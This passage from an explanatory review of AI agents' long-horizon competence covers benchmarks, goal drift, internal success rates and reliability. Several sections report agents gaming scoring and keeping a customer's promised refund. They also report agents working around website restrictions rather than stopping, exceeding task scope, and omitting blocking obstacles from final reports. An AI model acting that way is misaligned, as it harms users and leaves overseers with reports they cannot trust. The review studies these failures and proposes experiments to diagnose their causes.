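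METR's results don't show why models improved at designing evaluations. Skills from checkable work may have transferred, larger models may have better judgement, or developers may have trained the models on similar tasks, with people or other models as graders.

### Five days of open-ended optimisation

Some open-ended work does give clear feedback. In July, METR (2026) tested agents on one example, the NanoGPT speedrun. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on the same eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Competitors can test any idea within minutes, but they have to come up with the ideas themselves, and others have already found many of the good ones.

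METR had six models start from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and computing time for experiments. METR compared the models' progress with what the same progress would cost people. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that each 1% of speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. If $G(x)$ is the agent's speedup in percent after spending $x$ dollars, the horizon $x^*$ satisfies

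$$G(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{2500}$$

The agent is better value than the person for smaller budgets but worse for larger ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, at which point it had achieved a speedup of about 1.3%.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup by the end of the run | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
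| Horizon if 1% costs people $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Share of the speedup from changes the speedrun would accept | about 60% | about 50% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0. When METR reran their solutions many times, their apparent progress turned out to be random variation in training time. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun, so even the best agents added little. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, as the table shows, but the best two models have similar horizons under every assumption.

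The newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were still making progress after thousands of dollars of spending, with each doubling of spending adding a roughly similar amount. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 soon stopped finding anything. Some of the newer models' persistence came from METR's scaffold, which prompted agents to continue because they often reported that they had finished before they had tried very hard.

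The agents' main weakness was that they mostly adjusted settings. Most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 variants were new combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two best models' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. In one exception, GPT-5.5 examined the timings in its training logs and rewrote the way the program loads data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". The agents' many failures don't distinguish them from the human contributors, who also spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

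This helps explain why an agent that beats people on a $1,000 budget can lose to them on a $10,000 one. If the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, more steps don't help once it has found them, and a second run mostly turns up the same ones.

Some of the agents' gains also came from exploiting the scoring, which shows that an agent can follow its instructions for five days and still miss their purpose. Opus 4.8, for example, stopped training at the first measurement that reached the target accuracy. This met the stated goal, but the maintainer rejected the change as brittle.

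The test has several weaknesses. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran them inefficiently, though it doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons much. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether the two companies trained their models on the speedrun. In separate runs that started from a much older record, METR found that the training data had included later solutions. METR also didn't test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. The results show that agents got better at this work from one generation to the next, but developers changed both the size and the training of their models between generations, so the results don't separate the effects of the two.

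### Simulated businesses and games

Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to test whether models stay coherent over very long runs of easy steps. The agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for months of simulated time. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. A run can use more than 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, more than the $844 of the one person who tried, but its worst run finished below the $500 it had started with. Models forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived before they had, and then seldom recovered. In one run Claude decided that the business had closed, and when its account was still charged the daily fee, it tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Breakdowns weren't clearly linked to the point at which the context window filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't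 explain them. Self-conditioning might explain them, because a history full of increasingly alarmed messages makes another alarmed message likely.

Later models seldom break down like this. *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that simulates a full year, and its results are not comparable with those of the first. Gemini 3 Pro ended it with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Google said that Gemini 3 Pro used its tools and made decisions consistently for the whole year. The new problem was pursuing the goal too zealously. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money to protect its balance. The models' developers have not published the experiments that would show whether RL, larger models or something else stopped the breakdowns.

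Models have made similar progress at Pokémon games. When Anthropic had its models play Pokémon Red, Claude 3 Sonnet couldn't leave the house where the game begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the closely related Pokémon Blue that May. However, its scaffold was different, supplying a map of the places it had visited and calling on separate agents to solve some of the puzzles. The two results are therefore weak evidence of which model was better. Google reported that once the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the Gemini agent showed a familiar tendency to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans.

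Comparisons within one scaffold are more informative than comparisons across scaffolds. o3 needed 18,184 steps to finish Pokémon Red and GPT-5 needed 6,470, both in a scaffold that an independent developer built for OpenAI's models. But both models had been through extensive RL, so this comparison can't separate the effects of training and scale. Pokémon is also a familiar game, since the web is full of guides to it. A model that finishes it may be following a plan it has read many times, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' test followed a plan from the prompt.

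ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of unfamiliar tasks. It puts an agent into a small game without instructions or a stated goal, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July 2026. Training on particular tools can't easily explain the increase, because each game has its own rules. The organisation behind the test attributes the increase to better logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. If that is right, at least part of long-horizon competence comes from a general ability that RL on reasoning or a better pretrained model could have improved.

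UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of personal tasks that involve emails, calendars, receipts and chats. The choice of model usually mattered more than the scaffold, but the scaffold's influence grew with more powerful models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi but lower in Anthropic's Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Singhal and colleagues found that adding agent records to mid-training made their model much less sensitive to changes of scaffold, so a large drop in an unfamiliar scaffold may partly reflect what the model was trained on.

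### Holding to a goal

When an agent fails in a game or simulated business, it is hard to tell whether it lost its goal or never knew how to reach it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested goal loss separately in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave an agent a trading goal in a simulated stock market, then pressured it to pursue a competing one. In the hardest setting, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Every model drifted to some extent. As the history got longer, models became more likely to copy patterns from it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

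*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly kept to their goals even under pressure. The researchers then gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, and many of the models continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Post-training seems to have made drift much less likely to start without removing the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their running-total task. These were all large models, so the differences between model families suggest that the details of training matter.

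An agent might also remember its goal but put too little effort into pursuing it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They tested each model on the separate skills a task needs, calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared that with its actual performance. The tasks involved building with blocks in a simulated world. For example, a model that can estimate a block's height accurately by measuring it several times may measure only once when the estimate is part of a larger task.

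Most models did worse on the whole tasks than their skills allowed. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged a model to try harder changed it only moderately. Missing skills can't be the cause, since the method already accounts for them. The models lacked the tendency to use the skills they had, a gap that a little training should close on the elicitation view. Prompts alone did not close it, which counts against the simplest form of emergence. But the models had all been through post-training, which may have caused part of the gap, as Tsui suspected it did with models' failure to notice their own errors.

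Both tests give the agent its full goal, but people often leave parts of a goal unstated for the agent to find. UA.News reports that in one ShellBench task, the agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school 79.5% of the time. An agent that never notices such a constraint hasn't drifted from its goal, and remembering its instructions better would not help.

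## What deployed agents succeed and fail at

People who use agents at work also leave parts of a task unstated, and the task may change while the agent works. Lee notes that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well. Benchmarks leave most of this out. In 2026, AI companies began publishing how often agents succeed at tasks assigned by the companies' own staff.

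### Success rates inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI described how it measures the success of the coding agents its researchers use. An AI classifier judges whether the agent completed each task, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. It groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need. In November, using an updated method, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. The first two rows of the table show these results.

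| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are estimates from fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, not figures from OpenAI. The fit places the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two length ranges. The estimates are rough because two points always fit such a curve perfectly, and because the 80% horizons lie far below the task lengths OpenAI measured.

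On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The success rate was 46% on the shorter tasks and 35% on the longer ones. Under a constant hazard, the rate on the longer tasks would be about 21%, because doubling a task's length would square the success rate. As in METR's data, the likely reason for the difference is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, though errors in the estimated human times would also flatten the curve.

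OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect changes in the work that researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 80% of one kind of task and 25% of another. If the easier kind grows from a fifth of the work to three-fifths, overall success rises from 36% to 58% without any improvement in the agents. Overall success can also fall while agents improve, if researchers respond by giving them harder tasks.

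Some apparent successes may also be incomplete. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier could miss some of these mistakes.

The September report also counted successes in which a person had helped. Over the preceding six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who reminds an agent of a requirement or points out a bug helps it keep to the goal or recover from errors, so these successes are weaker evidence of long-horizon competence than successes without help.

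### Why agents monitor better than they code

In OpenAI's records, agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
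| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The agents did worst at a kind of coding, even though coding is what developers most often train agents to do. The differences in performance between tasks therefore don't simply follow the amount of agentic training. They don't follow the amount of relevant pretraining text either, since that text contains far more code than records of people monitoring training runs.

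The tasks probably differ in length and in how many steps must go right. An agent that monitors a run mostly reads measurements and reports problems, and one wrong reading need not affect the next. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, and work with a large private system that the model may never have seen in training. A company's own inference code may have little in common with the public repositories that developers use for RL. The low rate is therefore still compatible with dedicated training, if success depends on how closely the training resembles the task.

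Success rates showed a similar but smaller spread across broader categories. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar. Failures may have been easier for the classifier to detect in code, which can crash, than in messages or analyses, in which case the true spread is smaller.

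Researchers valued the agents highly despite these rates. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if failures are easy to spot and retrying is easy. In October, agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, so a researcher could try many tasks at once and discard the failures.

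People still supplied most of the main ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers also complained that agents lacked research taste. This fits METR's finding that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement, even when those tasks were short.

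AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tests whether agents can do such work on their own. The researchers obtained the main questions of two unpublished AI papers from the people who wrote them. They gave agents each question, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result shows that agents could work for days and still not produce research that experts would accept.

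METR (2025) noted in August that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet AI tools had slowed developers down in METR's own trial, where many tasks took about an hour. As a possible explanation, it suggested that RL with automatic scoring makes models better at work that software can check than at other work, so benchmarks overstate how useful the models are. This would be expected if long-horizon competence needs dedicated training. But benchmarks can also overstate usefulness regardless of how models are trained, because test suites don't check for problems that a colleague would object to, such as code that is hard to maintain.

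### Minutes at work and hours on benchmarks

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compares agents' success rates inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark results. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding estimates from METR's benchmark were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

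METR had not measured these models' 80% horizons, so Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures in this comparison from general capability scores. The estimated horizon doubles with every five index points, so a ten-point error would change it by a factor of four.

The human times also aren't directly comparable, because METR's testers don't know the project beforehand and an expert who does can be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. Applying the full factor of ten reduces the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times, or roughly two doublings. At the pace of late 2026, benchmark horizons double twice in about seven months.

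But a fixed difference between experts and testers can't explain why the gap is growing. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's measurements implied. Rough estimates from OpenAI's two success rates suggest that the 80% horizon grew by about a quarter between March and October, whereas a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown almost fourfold.

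Changes in delegation could explain the slow growth. When an agent becomes reliable at a simple job, researchers may stop describing the job carefully or ask for larger work instead. Vague short requests would then keep the 80% horizon low even as the agents improve. OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time. OpenAI could test this by running the new agents on a sample of researchers' requests from March.

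The comparison is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores don't predict how often agents succeed at work, but it does little to show that agents lack the abilities those scores suggest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

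### How long agents work before a person steps in

Most production agents work on their own for only short stretches. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 projects through interviews. They found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. They also found that 70% of teams rely on prompting off-the-shelf models without changing their weights, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate the results.

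Ten steps is far fewer than coding agents take on benchmarks, but the number reflects developers' decisions as well as what the models can do. A bank, for example, may want a person to approve every payment even if the agent rarely makes a mistake. The developers in the study named reliability as their biggest challenge, which suggests that some set short limits because they didn't trust the agents to go further. The survey is also a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

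The wide use of prompting shows that companies can often get useful agents without training models on their own tasks. But the off-the-shelf models they prompt have already been through post-training, and many through agentic training, so the agents' usefulness doesn't show that agentic competence emerges from scaling prediction alone.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed records of millions of interactions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a typical turn (the work between a user's message and the agent's stop) lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. These figures measure the agent's working time, so we can't compare them directly with METR's horizons.

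This growth was fairly smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Better models alone would probably have produced a jump at each release, so Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

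An agent can work for longer just because its users have changed how they supervise it, and becoming more competent can make it finish sooner. To measure competence, researchers need to know whether the work succeeded as well as how long it lasted.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Practitioners worry about reliability because an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again on the same task. The opposite of pass@k is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, which researchers often write as pass^k. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently, then

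$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 6% chance of succeeding in all four. The first number matters when someone can check the attempts and keep the best, and the second matters when the agent has to do a job every day unsupervised.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) defined twelve measures of reliability, which cover whether agents behave consistently, withstand small changes in their conditions, fail predictably and avoid severe errors. They tested 14 models on two agent benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had produced only small improvements in reliability.

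An agent's average success rate can rise while its consistency falls. Suppose an old agent always solves four tasks out of ten and never solves the other six. A new one always solves the same four and solves each of the others half the time. The average success rate rises from 40% to 70%, but users can no longer predict the outcome on those other six tasks.

If recent RL training only made models repeat solutions they already had, as in the elicitation view, outcomes should have become much more consistent. The small gains in reliability fit that view poorly. They would fit better if training had also enabled models to do new tasks some of the time. But the models also differed in pretraining, so a better test would measure pass^k on the same model before and after RL, as other researchers have done with pass@k.

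Even on very easy questions, models are less consistent than their scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and every family contained at least one prompt they could answer. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

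Simple arithmetic explains most of this drop. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right $0.97^4$, or about 89%, of the time. The best models' errors therefore seem to be scattered across families rather than concentrated in a few that the models can't handle at all. Weaker models were far less consistent, and the share of families in which they got some answers right was up to 80 points higher than the share in which they got every answer right.

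The exam consists of single questions, so it doesn't measure long-horizon competence. It does show how easily small error rates go unnoticed, and such errors add up over a long task. An agent's steps may be either more or less reliable than these answers, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that it would be surprising for a frontier model to get wrong, and many steps in real tasks are more routine.

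Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. An agent that misreads a screen may therefore keep acting on the mistake, however carefully it reasons. Practice at recovery would help only if something later revealed the error. The weakness may not be permanent, since frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM reliability*.

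### When an agent should have stopped

Some failures come from too much persistence. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Keeping to a goal and finding ways past obstacles are parts of long-horizon competence, but in these cases Claude failed to recognise that the obstacle was a limit it should respect.

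Agents also sometimes leave obstacles out of their final reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) found that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who doesn't know about the missing file may rely on a result that the agent guessed or only partly produced.

Rewarding completion could produce both failures. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a training task that is impossible within the rules. In 15 attempts it stops and explains why, and in one it gets around a restriction and passes the tests. If only passing earns a reward, GRPO gives the passing attempt a weight of about +3.9 and each of the others a weight of about −0.26. Training then makes the workaround more likely and stopping less likely, although stopping was the right decision. The same reward also reinforces trying another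 approach after an ordinary error, which is how RL could have improved recovery in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

The result of training depends on what the environment allows and rewards. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, thezvi argues that a vulnerable training environment is the easiest way to reinforce bad behaviour. Developers can fix the vulnerability, refuse to reward attempts that break the rules (as Reflection did with Beam), or reward an agent for explaining that a task is impossible.

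This behavior could come from pretraining, SFT or the scaffold as well as from RL. A model could learn workarounds from pretraining because programmers' forums are full of ways around permission errors, often with no discussion of whether the reader should have permission. SFT can teach persistence if developers keep only demonstrations that end in success. A scaffold can also encourage persistence through instructions not to stop until the task is finished.

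The evidence from newer models doesn't suggest one general drive to complete tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions in OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks, but left more obstacles out of their reports in two other tests. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced those omissions, so the models could report the obstacles but didn't do so reliably. Agents can also stop too early, as they often did in METR's speedrun.

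According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing security flaws* (2026), Google reports that the model took 26% fewer actions beyond the scope of a task and showed 29% less "under-service", which presumably means doing less than the user asked. If a single setting controlled persistence, reducing out-of-scope actions should have increased under-service. The results suggest that a model can learn when to continue and when to stop, although Google has not said which training changes were responsible.

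Researchers could test whether completion rewards cause excess persistence by saving a model at several points during RL and giving each version tasks that it can't complete within the rules. If the rewards are the cause, workarounds should become more common as training continues. Researchers could then train two copies from the same starting point and reward honest stopping in only one. If only the other copy became more likely to break the rules, the difference in rewards would be the cause. They could also prompt a base model in the same scaffold to measure how often workarounds occur before any post-training, though its weaker tool use could hide some attempts.

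### What records of use can say about causes

Success rates in companies' records, like METR's measurements, can't show how much is due to scale and how much to agentic training, because every agent in use has had both. The tasks people delegate also change over time.

Records of human interventions could show what agents still need help with. Researchers could sort them by whether the person restated the goal, pointed out an error or fixed a problem with a tool. If newer agents mostly needed fewer corrections after errors, that would fit what RL did in small models. If they mostly needed fewer explanations of the project, better knowledge or longer memory would be a more likely cause. Neither pattern would prove the cause, but either would help developers choose which controlled experiments to run.

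A company could also run such an experiment during normal work by randomly assigning incoming tasks to two agents that have the same pretrained model and scaffold but different amounts of agentic training. Users wouldn't know which agent they had, so they couldn't give one of them easier work. The company could test the effect of scale in the same way, by comparing two sizes of pretrained model after the same agentic training.

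Keeping one older agent in the random assignment would also help correct the monthly figures. Its weights don't change, so if its success rate falls over time in an unchanged scaffold, the tasks have probably become harder, and newer agents have improved more than their own success rates show.
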